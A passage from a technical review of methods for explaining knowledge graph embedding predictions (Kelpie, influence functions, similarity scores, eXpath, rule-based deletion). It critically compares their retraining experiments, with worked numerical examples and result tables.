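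If the USA ranks first for the full copy and seventh for the reduced one, the relevance is 6. Rossi and colleagues compare the reduced copy with the full copy rather than with Obama's original vector, because a newly trained vector can differ slightly from the original even with identical facts. Using two copies removes some of that difference.

For sufficient explanations, Kelpie trains copies of ten other entities, with and without the added facts, and measures the fraction of the possible improvement for each. If the USA rises from 101st to 11th for Piaf, it has gained 90 of the 100 places available, so her result is 0.9. The relevance is the average of the ten results.

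Training a copy of an average entity in FB15k-237 means fitting one vector to 37 facts, instead of fitting every vector in the model to the whole graph.

### Searching for combinations

Twenty facts can form 190 pairs, 1,140 sets of three and 4,845 sets of four. Kelpie stops at sets of four because Rossi and colleagues found that longer explanations rarely added anything useful. It tests every fact alone, then pairs, threes and fours. Within each size, it starts with the sets whose members have the highest average relevance.

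Kelpie stops searching at the first set that passes a threshold. The threshold is 0.9 for sufficient explanations and a drop of five places for necessary ones, although a drop of one place is enough to displace a top answer. The stricter five-place threshold gives more effective explanations but takes longer, and it can make Kelpie reject a smaller set that already meets the definition.

Kelpie can also stop searching sets of a given size early. When a set is less relevant than the best one of its size so far, Kelpie divides the set's relevance by the best value. A ratio of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of moving on to the next size. In practice, Kelpie uses the average relevance of the last ten sets, so that one bad result matters less. If no set passes the threshold, Kelpie returns the most relevant one it found. It therefore doesn't guarantee the smallest or strongest explanation. Facts that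 matter only in combination are especially easy to miss, because their low individual relevances put the combination near the bottom of the list.

This search needs a few dozen or a few hundred tests. Rossi and colleagues also tried KernelSHAP, a general method for dividing credit among inputs, and it needed hundreds of thousands.

### What the frozen vectors change

Kelpie needs no Hessian or damping, and training can move the copy's vector any distance. In the earlier one-parameter model with two facts, training a copy without one fact gives the exact change of −1/6, while the plain influence function gives −1/9. Kelpie works for any model that learns embeddings, although each model needs its own code for training a copy.

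The error comes from everything that stays fixed. Suppose that Ana's vector is a single number *a* and Lisbon's is a single number *l*. Two facts link them, "born in" and "lives in", each with a loss of ½(*a* + *l* − 3)². Ana has one other fact, with a loss of ½*a*², and each of Lisbon's other facts has a loss of ½*l*². Removing Ana's birthplace changes her number as follows:

| Lisbon's other facts | Full retraining | Kelpie | Plain influence function |
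|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.200 | −0.300 | −0.120 |
| 10 | −0.446 | −0.469 | −0.293 |
| 100 | −0.494 | −0.497 | −0.329 |

With one other fact about Lisbon, Kelpie overstates the change by half because it keeps Lisbon's number fixed at a value the deleted fact helped to determine. In full retraining, Lisbon's number would fall too, and the remaining "lives in" fact would then pull Ana's number back up. With a hundred other facts, Lisbon's number hardly moves and Kelpie is almost exact. Kelpie should therefore work best when the entity's neighbours have many facts of their own, even if the entity itself has few. The influence function lets both numbers move, but it understates the change in every row, as it did in the one-parameter model.

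Kelpie's restriction is roughly the reverse of CRIAGE's. For the target (Ana, nationality, Portugal), Kelpie changes Ana's vector, whereas CRIAGE changes Portugal's. Kelpie can select Ana's birthplace as an explanation, but not the fact that Lisbon is in Portugal, because that fact doesn't mention her. If it removes (Ana, lives in, Portugal), it estimates the effect on Ana's vector but misses the effect on Portugal's. It also keeps ConvE's shared network fixed.

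Sun, Shi and Tong (2024) warn in *eXpath* that a copy with few facts may fit them so closely that the original answer always ranks first. Every candidate then gets a relevance of zero, even if some lower the score considerably. *eXpath* therefore uses changes in score.

The size of the freezing error on real graphs is unknown, because Rossi and colleagues do not compare each candidate's rank change in the copies with its rank change under full retraining. They plot the averages that guide the search against what they call "true relevance", but that also comes from trained copies.

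### Results after full retraining

They did test whether the selected facts matter. For each of three models (TransE, ComplEx and ConvE) on each of five datasets, they took 100 correct predictions of the object, removed the facts in all 100 explanations from the training data together, and retrained the model once. Hits@1 and MRR were both 1 before the removal.

Their strongest competitor was Data Poisoning, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. It shifts the subject's embedding slightly in the direction that lowers the target's score, then selects the fact about the subject whose own score worsens most. It removes one fact per prediction, so Rossi and colleagues also ran a version of Kelpie limited to one fact. The table shows how far Hits@1 and MRR fell on three of the datasets:

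| Model | Method | WN18RR Hits@1 | WN18RR MRR | FB15k-237 Hits@1 | FB15k-237 MRR | YAGO3-10 Hits@1 | YAGO3-10 MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | Kelpie, up to 4 facts | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| TransE | Kelpie, 1 fact | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| TransE | Data Poisoning | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| ComplEx | Kelpie, up to 4 facts | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
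| ComplEx | Kelpie, 1 fact | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| ComplEx | Data Poisoning | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ConvE | Kelpie, up to 4 facts | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| ConvE | Kelpie, 1 fact | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| ConvE | Data Poisoning | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The full version of Kelpie lowered Hits@1 more than Data Poisoning did in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. CRIAGE, tested on ComplEx and ConvE, lowered Hits@1 by only 0.03 to 0.29. Rossi and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on ten other samples of 100 predictions and got similar values.

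When each method was limited to one fact, however, Data Poisoning lowered Hits@1 more than Kelpie did in nine of the 15 combinations, and MRR in 11. Rossi and colleagues call Kelpie's single-fact results comparable to the best competitors and say they confirm that training copies finds the most relevant facts. But Data Poisoning, which uses only a small shift along the gradient, did slightly better with much less computation. Sun and colleagues later found a similar difference on four of these datasets. Averaged over five runs, Data Poisoning lowered Hits@1 by 56% and single-fact Kelpie lowered it by 50%.

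Kelpie therefore does better in this test because it removes more facts. That can be a real advantage. For the prediction that the town of Penarth is in Wales, the competing methods removed the fact that Penarth is in South Wales, and the model still made the prediction. Kelpie also removed the facts that Penarth is in Glamorgan and in the Vale of Glamorgan, and the model no longer made it. However, the experiment did not compare Kelpie's explanations with random sets of facts of the same size. On WN18RR, the explanations for ComplEx contained 3.2 facts on average, and an average entity there has only about four, so Kelpie may often have removed most of what the model had learned about the subject.

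To check that the explanations were no longer than necessary, Rossi and colleagues put a random part of each one back into the training data and retrained. The drop in Hits@1 shrank by 39–76%, depending on the model and dataset. This is weak evidence that the explanations are minimal. The test put back about half of each longer explanation, so losing around half the effect would be unsurprising even if some facts were unnecessary. Explanations with only one fact became empty, so they automatically lost their whole effect.

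Sufficient explanations give stronger evidence for real training. Rossi and colleagues added each explanation to ten random entities, 1,000 in all for each model and dataset, and counted how many then got the intended answer. For ConvE on WN18RR, single-fact Kelpie succeeded for 86% of the entities and Data Poisoning for 37%. On YAGO3-10, the figures were 81% and 37%. Changing an unrelated entity's answer requires moving its embedding a long way, and ConvE's slopes change along the way, so a small shift predicts the result poorly. For ComplEx, where the slope with respect to the subject is the same everywhere, the two methods were nearly equal on both datasets. Data Poisoning was at some disadvantage because Rossi and colleagues had to adapt it to a task it was not designed for.

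Full Kelpie's sufficient explanations worked much less well for TransE, converting 12% of entities on WN18RR and 5% on YAGO3-10. Rossi and colleagues attribute this to TransE having learned little on these datasets that could carry over to other entities. In their results for TransE and ConvE on FB15k-237, sufficient explanations were longer than necessary ones by almost one fact on average, although they write that necessary explanations were always longer for the same model and dataset.

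Some explanations exposed odd patterns in the data. Models trained on YAGO3-10 predicted that the footballer Benedict Vilakazi was born in Soweto, and the sufficient explanation was that he played for the Mpumalanga Black Aces. Other birthplace predictions relied on football clubs or national teams. YAGO3-10 contains a lot of information about football and little personal information, so a player's team was apparently the best available predictor of his birthplace.

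### Running time and reproduction

Rossi and colleagues report that an explanation generally takes seconds or minutes. With the filter, the time stayed nearly constant for entities with up to 350 facts, whereas without it the time grew almost exponentially with the number of facts about the subject.

SIGMOD, the database conference that published the paper, also had an outside researcher check the experiments. In *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*, Kondylakis reran ten combinations of model, dataset and explanation type with the original code and got similar results. Rossi and colleagues had suggested this subset because the main experiments alone would take over four months. That averages about an hour for each of the 3,000 Kelpie explanations, although the total also includes retraining the models and probably running the other methods. The report confirms that the code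 produces the published numbers, but it does not test the approximation itself.

### Shortening the search

Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2024), in *Explanation of Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs*, reduce the number of copies that Kelpie has to train by grouping similar facts and removing or adding each group as a whole. In their example, the actor Keanu Reeves has eight facts, which fall into three groups: four cyberpunk films, two time-travel films and two directors he worked with. Grouping leaves only seven possible combinations, compared with 162 sets of up to four individual facts. Finer versions split a group when its members have different links to other entities.

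They also changed the filter to rank paths through entities of similar types higher. Honolulu and Obamacare may both be one link away from the USA, but Honolulu is a place, like the USA, so Obama's birth there ranks above his signing of Obamacare. This had almost no effect on the number of tests.

The coarsest grouping reduced the number of tests for necessary explanations by 12% to 67% across three models and three datasets. For 100 ConvE predictions on DB100K, a dataset from DBpedia, the number of tests fell from 1,590 to 1,083, and the drop in Hits@1 grew from 0.60 to 0.84. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, though, the drop was larger than Kelpie's in four, smaller in four and equal in one.

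The gains may also come partly from removing more facts. To explain the prediction that the actress Gabourey Sidibe is American, Kelpie selected three of her films and television series, and the coarsest grouping selected seven. Barile and colleagues argue that the longer explanation is still easy to read, because the groups summarise it as films and television series with Sidibe in the cast.

A shorter explanation may be more useful to a reader. *LP-DIXIT* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) used language models in place of users and measured how much an explanation improved their ability to make predictions. Explanations with a single fact worked best. This differs from what Kelpie's tests measure, since one fact can make a prediction understandable even when several others would sustain the prediction without it.

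Sun and colleagues also train copies, but far fewer of them. Their method, eXpath, looks for paths of up to three links between the subject and the object and groups them by their sequence of relations. It trains copies of both entities, leaving out every fact that uses a given relation, and discards a path unless this lowers the prediction's score at both ends. It then checks how reliably the remaining patterns hold across the graph and selects the facts with the most support.

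Removing up to four facts chosen by eXpath lowered MRR by 66% on average across three models and four datasets, compared with 59% for Kelpie. eXpath took 26 seconds per prediction and Kelpie took 66. The gap in MRR does not seem to be due to Kelpie being limited to facts about the subject, because eXpath still lowered MRR by 66% under the same limit. The limit could have held Kelpie back because the comparison included predictions of the subject as well as the object.

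However, facts about the object can matter in individual cases. For the prediction that Jonathan Pryce acted in the third *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, removing the four facts chosen by Kelpie lowered the average reciprocal rank by 58%. Removing the facts chosen by eXpath, which were mostly about Pryce's roles in the other films, lowered it by almost 100%. The film had 96 training facts and Pryce had 32.

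## Do simple similarity scores find the same facts?

The methods so far all estimate how a model would change without a given training fact. Picking the training fact that most resembles the prediction takes much less computation, but it assumes that the model treats similar facts alike. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several similarity scores with the influence function. Deleting the facts chosen by the best similarity score damaged predictions about as much as deleting those chosen by the influence function.

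### Comparing vectors and gradients

A similarity score needs a vector for each triple. Bhardwaj and colleagues get one by stopping the scoring function just before it adds up the components. In DistMult, the vector *f* of a triple is the position-by-position product of its three embeddings. For (Ana, nationality, Portugal) in the earlier example, *f* is (3, 0.5, 0.5), which adds up to the score of 4. They compare the target *z* with a training fact *x* in three ways:

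$$\text{dot product: } f(z)^{\top} f(x) \qquad \text{distance: } -\lVert f(z)-f(x)\rVert \qquad \text{cosine: } \frac{f(z)^{\top} f(x)}{\lVert f(z)\rVert\,\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

The dot product favours long vectors. Suppose one training fact has the vector (1.5, 0.25, 0.25), which points in the same direction as the target's, and another has (2, 6, 4). Their dot products with the target are 4.75 and 11, so the second fact ranks higher. Their cosines are 1.00 and 0.48 and their distances from the target are 1.5 and 6.6, so both measures rank the first fact higher.

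Three more scores compare gradients in the same ways. Write *g*(*z*) and *g*(*x*) for the gradients of the loss on the target and on the training fact. The influence function and the gradient dot product are then

$$g(z)^{\top} H^{-1} g(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(z)^{\top} g(x)$$

If the Hessian *H* is the identity matrix, so is its inverse, and the two formulas are the same. The gradient dot product is therefore an influence function that assumes the loss curves equally in every direction and the parameters don't interact.

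The gradient cosine also does not depend on gradient size, so a fact that the model fits almost perfectly can still have the highest cosine. This may help when the scores are tested by retraining from scratch, because such a fact may have moved the vectors a long way early in training, before its gradient shrank.

### Deleting the top-ranked fact

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the scores in the deletion tests described earlier, removing the highest-scoring neighbouring fact for each of 100 predictions. For TransE on WN18RR they used only 15 predictions, because the model ranked only 15 test facts first. The table gives the MRR after retraining; before the deletions it was 1.00. Data Poisoning is the embedding-shift method that Rossi and colleagues compared with Kelpie.

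| Method | WN18RR DistMult | WN18RR ComplEx | WN18RR ConvE | WN18RR TransE | FB15k-237 DistMult | FB15k-237 ComplEx | FB15k-237 ConvE | FB15k-237 TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neighbour | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| CRIAGE | 0.73 | – | error | – | 0.62 | – | error | – |
| Data Poisoning | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
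| Triple dot product | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Triple distance | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Triple cosine | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Influence function | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

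For DistMult on WN18RR, the triple cosine lowered MRR to 0.25 and the influence function lowered it to 0.28, a difference too small to matter with 100 predictions. CRIAGE did much worse, lowering MRR only to 0.73. Its formula assumes binary cross-entropy, and these models used a different loss. But the gap remained when Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained DistMult with binary cross-entropy, with CRIAGE lowering MRR to 0.67 and the triple cosine lowering it to 0.12.

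The triple cosine took 0.07 seconds for all 100 DistMult predictions on WN18RR, while the influence function took 79 minutes.

The exception is ConvE on WN18RR, where choosing facts by the distance or cosine between triple vectors did less damage than choosing them at random, although the gradient scores worked well. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the vectors are less useful because ConvE's deeper network produces them. A more specific explanation depends on the kind of fact that the successful methods probably found.

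### Problems with the test

All 100 deletions went into a single retraining run, so this is a looser test than leave-one-out retraining. A deletion meant for one prediction can also worsen another, and the run doesn't measure any fact's influence separately. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022) argue in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that such overlaps are rare when there are few targets. This seems reasonable for WN18RR, because 100 facts are about 0.1% of the training data and most entities have only a few neighbours.

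They found a more serious problem in how the test filtered the rankings. Normally, other known correct answers don't count against a prediction. But after the deletions, Bhardwaj and colleagues removed the deleted facts and all test facts except the 100 targets from the list of known answers. As a result, if the expected answer was one of Barack Obama's daughters, the other daughter could count as a wrong answer.

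Betz and colleagues applied this changed filter to ComplEx on FB15k-237 without retraining the model. MRR fell from 1.00 to 0.76, compared with 0.62 after the deletions and retraining, so the filter caused almost two thirds of the apparent drop in MRR. The filter also affects the Gradient Rollback results from the same experiment.

Betz and colleagues then repeated the test with the original filter and averaged five runs because the results varied considerably. They left out TransE, CRIAGE and the influence function, and added a method of their own that uses only the training data.

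Their method starts with AnyBURL, a program that searches the graph for rules. Under one rule, people born in a place have the nationality of the country where it is located. Its confidence, the share of its predictions that are correct, is 0.76. The rule links the Japanese nationality of the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro to her birth in Tokyo, just as a person would link Ana's nationality to Lisbon. For each prediction, the method finds the rule with the highest confidence that leads to it and deletes the fact the rule relies on. If the rule relies on two facts, the method deletes one at random. Learning the rules took 100 seconds per dataset, and each prediction then took about 0.05 seconds.

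| Method | WN18RR DistMult | WN18RR ComplEx | WN18RR ConvE | FB15k-237 DistMult | FB15k-237 ComplEx | FB15k-237 ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neighbour | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Data Poisoning | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Triple dot product | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Triple distance | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
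| Triple cosine | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Rules | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The large effects on WN18RR are still credible. On FB15k-237, the best methods beat a random neighbour by only 0.04 to 0.06, and retraining with nothing deleted lowers MRR about as much as deleting a random neighbour does. The original FB15k-237 values (0.56 for the triple cosine, 0.60 for the influence function, 0.62 for CRIAGE and 0.66 for a random neighbour) are therefore poor evidence about which method is best.

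### The reverse fact

On WN18RR, the rules do nearly the same damage as the best similarity scores, and Betz and colleagues explain why many of these predictions are easy to disrupt. One of the dataset's relations links words derived from each other, such as "break" and "breakable", in both directions. The test set may contain (breakable, related form, break) while the training set contains (break, related form, breakable). The rule that reverses such facts has a confidence of 0.92. Choosing only targets that the model ranks first in both directions makes these pairs especially common.

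In DistMult, a fact and its reverse have identical triple vectors, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Their cosine is 1 and their distance is 0, so ranking by either score puts the reverse fact first (barring ties) whenever it is in the training data. The dot product can rank a fact with a longer vector above it. ComplEx behaves like DistMult if the relation's vector has no imaginary part, which is how ComplEx represents relations that hold in both directions.

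ConvE's network treats subject and object differently, so a fact and its reverse can have dissimilar triple vectors. But Bhardwaj and colleagues trained each model to predict both the object from the subject and the subject from the object. If ConvE uses the same network for both tasks, as their description suggests, a fact and its reverse have the same loss and therefore the same gradient. That would explain why the gradient cosine finds the reverse fact in ConvE but the triple cosine doesn't.

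The result for random deletion also fits. Two average WN18RR entities have about eight training facts between them. If one of the eight is the reverse fact and deleting it lowers MRR by 0.75, random deletion should lower MRR by about 0.09 on average. The measured drops were between 0.08 and 0.11.

For DistMult and ComplEx on WN18RR, similarity scores and gradient scores probably select mostly the same facts, although neither experiment measured how often they matched. But finding a near-copy of the prediction is easy, so these results give little evidence about whether similarity scores would find a fact such as Ana's birthplace, which has a different relation and object from the prediction about her nationality.

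None of TransE's 15 targets on WN18RR uses the "related form" relation, so they give a rough idea of which facts have the highest triple cosine when there is no reverse fact. In 13 of the 15 cases, the highest-scoring fact has the same relation as the target.

### Why the Hessian seemed unnecessary

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that choosing influential facts may not require the inverse Hessian, which takes a lot of computation. This seems to contradict Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who found that leaving it out lowered the rank correlation with actual retraining on Nations from 0.99 to 0.12.

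However, the two experiments measured different things. A deletion test uses only the fact at the top of the ranking, while a rank correlation depends on every position. Suppose five facts have true influences of 10, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A score that puts the most influential fact on top and reverses the other four has a Spearman correlation of 0 and a Kendall correlation of −0.2, but it would do as well as the true ranking in a deletion test.

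The top fact is also easier to find on WN18RR. If the reverse fact has the same gradient *g* as the target, the influence function gives it the value *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*, which is positive whenever the Hessian *H* is positive definite. As long as that holds, errors in the curvature change the size of this value but not its sign. On Nations, an object has about 114 training facts, and many of them probably have similar influence, in which case small errors in the curvature can reorder them.

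The two studies also computed influence functions differently. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the full Hessian, while Bhardwaj and colleagues approximated it with random sampling and damping. Some of the agreement between the influence function and the gradient dot product may therefore come from this rough approximation. A more accurate Hessian might help on FB15k-237, where a prediction seldom has a single obvious source.

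### Shifting the embedding

Data Poisoning also avoids the Hessian. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, give formulas for the small shift ε in the subject's vector *s* (η sets its size) and for the benefit of deleting a fact about the subject, (*s*, *r*′, *o*′):

$$\epsilon = -\eta\,\frac{\partial \psi(z)}{\partial s}, \qquad \text{benefit of deletion} = \psi(s, r', o') - \lambda\,\psi(s+\epsilon,\, r', o')$$

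The idea is to delete facts that would resist the shift. In DistMult with λ = 1 (λ here is a weight, unrelated to damping), the benefit simplifies to η times the dot product of two vectors. One is the elementwise product of the target's relation and object vectors, and the other is the same product for the fact. This resembles the gradient dot product for the subject's vector, without the factor for how strongly the fact still pulls on it. If λ is less than 1, the benefit also includes part of the fact's own score, which had no correlation with the fact's influence in the test on Nations.

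Zhang and colleagues tested the method on older benchmarks, again making all the changes at once. On WN18, the predecessor of WN18RR, deleting one fact per target lowered TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.11, while random deletions lowered it to 0.36. Choosing the facts took 0.13 seconds per target on a laptop.

They also deleted five facts per target about neighbouring entities instead of the target's own entities. This lowered TransE's MRR on WN18 from 0.39 to 0.35. Random deletions of the same kind raised it to 0.44, so a drop of 0.04 is weak evidence that these more distant facts matter.

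Later results for the method differ widely. With ComplEx on WN18RR, Rossi and colleagues found that it lowered Hits@1 by 0.75, Bhardwaj and colleagues by 0.23, and Betz and colleagues by 0.05. Zhang and colleagues had not published their code, so Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote their own version, which Betz and colleagues reused. This version considers facts about both entities, whereas Rossi and colleagues used only facts about the subject. It's unclear whether this difference explains such a large gap.

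### Similar examples

*Explaining Link Predictions in Knowledge Graph Embedding Models with Influential Examples* (Janik and Costabello, 2022) uses similar entities instead of similar triples. Its method, ExamplE, finds the 25 entities closest to the subject and the 25 closest to the object, and returns any training facts that connect the two groups through the target's relation. For the prediction that Billy Idol speaks English, the closest examples are that Johnny Marr speaks English and that Chester Bennington speaks English.

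Janik and Costabello tested whether such examples influence a prediction by removing them and retraining TransE, using one very confident prediction per dataset. On FB15k-237, after ten epochs of training, removing all the examples lowered the prediction's probability by 5.7 percentage points, while removing random facts with the same relation lowered it by 14.6 points. From 40 epochs onwards, no removal on FB15k-237 or WN18RR lowered the probability by even 0.1 points. These figures give little support for Janik and Costabello's claim that their method outperforms the baselines. However, one prediction per dataset is too few to rule the method out, especially since a very confident prediction is hard to weaken.

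Similar examples may still help a reader understand a prediction. But an example can be similar without being influential, because the model could have learned the same pattern from hundreds of other English speakers in the graph.

*From Latent to Lucid* (2024) presents KGEPrisma, a method that looks for patterns shared by the surroundings of entities with similar embeddings and turns them into readable rules and facts. Unlike the rules of Betz and colleagues, these depend on the trained model. A method that uses only the training data selects the same fact whichever model made the prediction, so it can't explain why DistMult and ConvE give different answers.

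### Facts that matter to the whole model

Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Margins*, ask which training facts matter to a model's overall accuracy. They calculate a separation margin for each training fact by comparing its score with those of competing objects:

$$\mathrm{Sep}(s,r,o) = \psi(s,r,o) - Q_{0.99}$$

Here *Q*₀.₉₉ is the 99th percentile of the competing objects' scores. The competitors are all entities that the training graph doesn't list as answers for that subject and relation. A fact with a positive margin can still rank below up to about 145 competitors in FB15k-237, which has 14,541 entities.

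Memariani and colleagues sorted the training facts by margin and deleted between 2% and 10% of them from the bottom, the top or one of three ranges in between. They retrained the model after each deletion and measured its MRR on the whole test set. Across six models and seven datasets, the largest drop usually came from deleting facts in one of the middle ranges. For DistMult on FB15k-237, the most damaging deletions lowered MRR by 4.6% when they removed 2% of the facts and by 17.1% when they removed 10%.

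They suggest that the model has barely learned the facts with the lowest margins, and that other facts support the ones with the highest margins. Facts in the middle would then affect the rankings and be harder to replace. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the results list only the most damaging of six selections, one of which is random. If the choice of facts made no difference, a middle range would still be the most damaging half the time, and the random selection only one time in six. Some results also look unstable. For Keci, another embedding model, the largest drop on FB15k-237 was 12% after deleting 8% of the facts and 61% after deleting 10%.

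A fact's importance to the whole model can be very different from its influence on one prediction. Ana's birthplace could decide her predicted nationality and still have almost no effect on an average over FB15k-237's 20,466 test facts. Similarly, the model fits the facts with the lowest margins badly, so they tend to have large gradients and strongly affect particular vectors, but deleting them seldom caused the largest drop in overall accuracy. Margins also rank the training facts in the same order for every prediction, so they can't explain why the model chose Portugal for Ana.

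## What if several facts support a prediction together?

A fact that helps produce a prediction can have almost no measured influence on it, because leave-one-out retraining keeps every other fact in place, and one of them may have the same effect on the model. When two facts work only as a pair, the method attributes their whole joint effect to each of them.

### Two small examples

Suppose Ana was born in Lisbon and lives there, and either fact is enough for a model to predict Portuguese nationality. The one-parameter model from earlier can represent this, with Portugal's score as the parameter and a weaker ridge penalty of 0.1. With both facts, the score is 0.952. Removing one fact lowers it to 0.909, and removing both lowers it to 0. If Spain scores 0.5, Portugal loses first place only when both facts are removed.

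The opposite case can occur in a DistMult model with one number per vector: 2 for Ana, 1 for "nationality" and 2 for Portugal, which gives a score of 4. Suppose that Ana's number depends only on the fact that states her birthplace, that Portugal's depends only on the fact that Lisbon is in Portugal, and that regularisation returns each number to 0 if its fact is removed. Removing either fact or both then lowers the score to 0.

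| Example | Influence of one fact | Influence of the other | Sum | Influence of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either fact is enough | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.087 | 0.952 |
| Both facts are needed | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The sum of the single influences is one eleventh of the joint influence in the first example and twice the joint influence in the second. Better estimates of the single influences would not correct these differences, because the values in the table are exact.

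Influence functions can't represent either case, because they multiply every fact's gradient by the same inverse Hessian. The estimate for a set of facts *X* is therefore always the sum of the single estimates:

$$I(X,z) \approx -\nabla\psi(z)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{x\in X}\nabla L(x,\hat\theta) = \sum_{x \in X} I(x,z)$$

In the first example, the estimated influence is 0.023 for each fact and 0.045 for both together, which is 1/21 of their true joint influence of 0.952. A Newton step that first subtracts the curvature of both facts gives the true value exactly. But each set of facts needs a separate calculation, and 20 facts form 6,195 sets of up to four.

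### Estimating the influence of groups

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how much this matters. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, then removed 1,700 groups of examples from each dataset, one group at a time, and retrained. The groups made up between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and most consisted of similar examples, which should make the estimates as bad as possible. The summed influences were usually too small, but they ranked the groups in nearly the same order as retraining did, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Some of this agreement probably comes from group size, since the largest groups were a hundred times bigger than the smallest.

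Summed influence does not always rank groups well. On synthetic data, Koh and colleagues constructed groups whose summed influence had the opposite sign to the Newton estimate. They also worked out the case of *k* identical copies of one example. If each copy supplies a share *h* of the curvature in its direction, the Newton estimate is 1/(1 − *kh*) times the summed influence. For Ana's two facts, *h* is 0.476 and the factor is 21. The factor grows this large only when few other examples remain in the same direction, which is a realistic risk in a sparse graph such as WN18RR.

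*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a term for the interactions within a group. When half the training images were removed from a logistic regression model of handwritten digits, the new estimate had an over 55% higher correlation with retraining than the old one. For a small neural network, both estimates were too low and neither correlated significantly with retraining. An extra term also helps little when facts are strongly redundant. In Ana's case, keeping the second term of the expansion raises the estimate from 0.045 to 0.089, still far below 0.952.

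A later paper, *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024), studies a greedy method for finding the most influential set of examples in linear regression. The method removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates all the influences and repeats. It can handle examples whose effects partly cancel out. The proof for pairs assumes, among other things, that the most influential single example belongs to the most influential pair.

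That assumption fails when facts are redundant. Suppose that two further facts each have an influence of 0.2 on Portugal's score, independently of everything else. The greedy method removes one of them, then the other, and lowers the score by 0.4. It never tries removing Ana's birthplace and residence together, which would lower the score by 0.952. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) explains that a method that only adds to its earlier choices cannot reach any of the best sets of a given size if one of those choices belongs to none of them. Kelpie's search can also miss a pair like Ana's birthplace and residence.

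### Redundancy in a real graph

Sun and colleagues report a likely case from FB15k, the predecessor of FB15k-237. ComplEx predicted, as mentioned earlier, that Jonathan Pryce acted in the third *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. One piece of evidence is his role in the second film, which the graph links to the third twice, once as sequel and once as prequel. Single-fact Kelpie removed the sequel fact, and the AnyBURL explainer, the rule-based method of Betz and colleagues, removed the prequel fact. Neither removal weakened the prediction, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the remaining link. They did not test this explanation by removing both links and nothing else.

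Their results for the animated film *Porco Rosso* show the opposite error. ConvE predicted that the film is from Japan. Removing the film's link to its director, Hayao Miyazaki, lowered the average reciprocal rank by 62%, removing its link to the Japanese language lowered it by 73%, and removing both lowered it by 74%. Adding the single effects would give a drop of 135%, which is impossible. Part of the overlap comes from the measure, since reciprocal rank can't fall much further once an answer has left the top few places.

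Across three models, removing the single fact eXpath selected lowered MRR by an average of 22% on FB15k and FB15k-237, and removing up to four facts lowered it by 41%. On the sparser WN18 and WN18RR, the drop grew from 77% to 92%. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger increase on the dense graphs to the number of related facts that remain after one is removed. This is plausible, but the sparse graphs also had less room for a further drop.

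They also combined pairs of methods by keeping, for each prediction, whichever single-fact explanation hurt it more. No combination lowered MRR by more than about 55%, and they conclude that single facts have an inherent limit. The result doesn't establish this, because a search through every training fact might find better explanations. Keeping the larger of two drops also inflates the measured effect, because retraining results vary by chance.

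### Short explanations or effective ones

Since removing more facts usually does more damage, Lonardi and colleagues argue that researchers should judge explanations by their length as well as their effect. For a set of facts *X*, they set two goals:

$$\text{minimise } |X|, \qquad \text{maximise } \Psi(X) = \text{rank after retraining without } X - \text{original rank}$$

One explanation beats another only if it is at least as effective and at least as short, and better in at least one of these ways. Suppose removing one fact pushes a prediction from 1st to 16th place, and removing two facts pushes it to 31st. Neither explanation beats the other, because the second is more effective but also longer. The explanations that no other explanation beats form a trade-off curve called a Pareto front.

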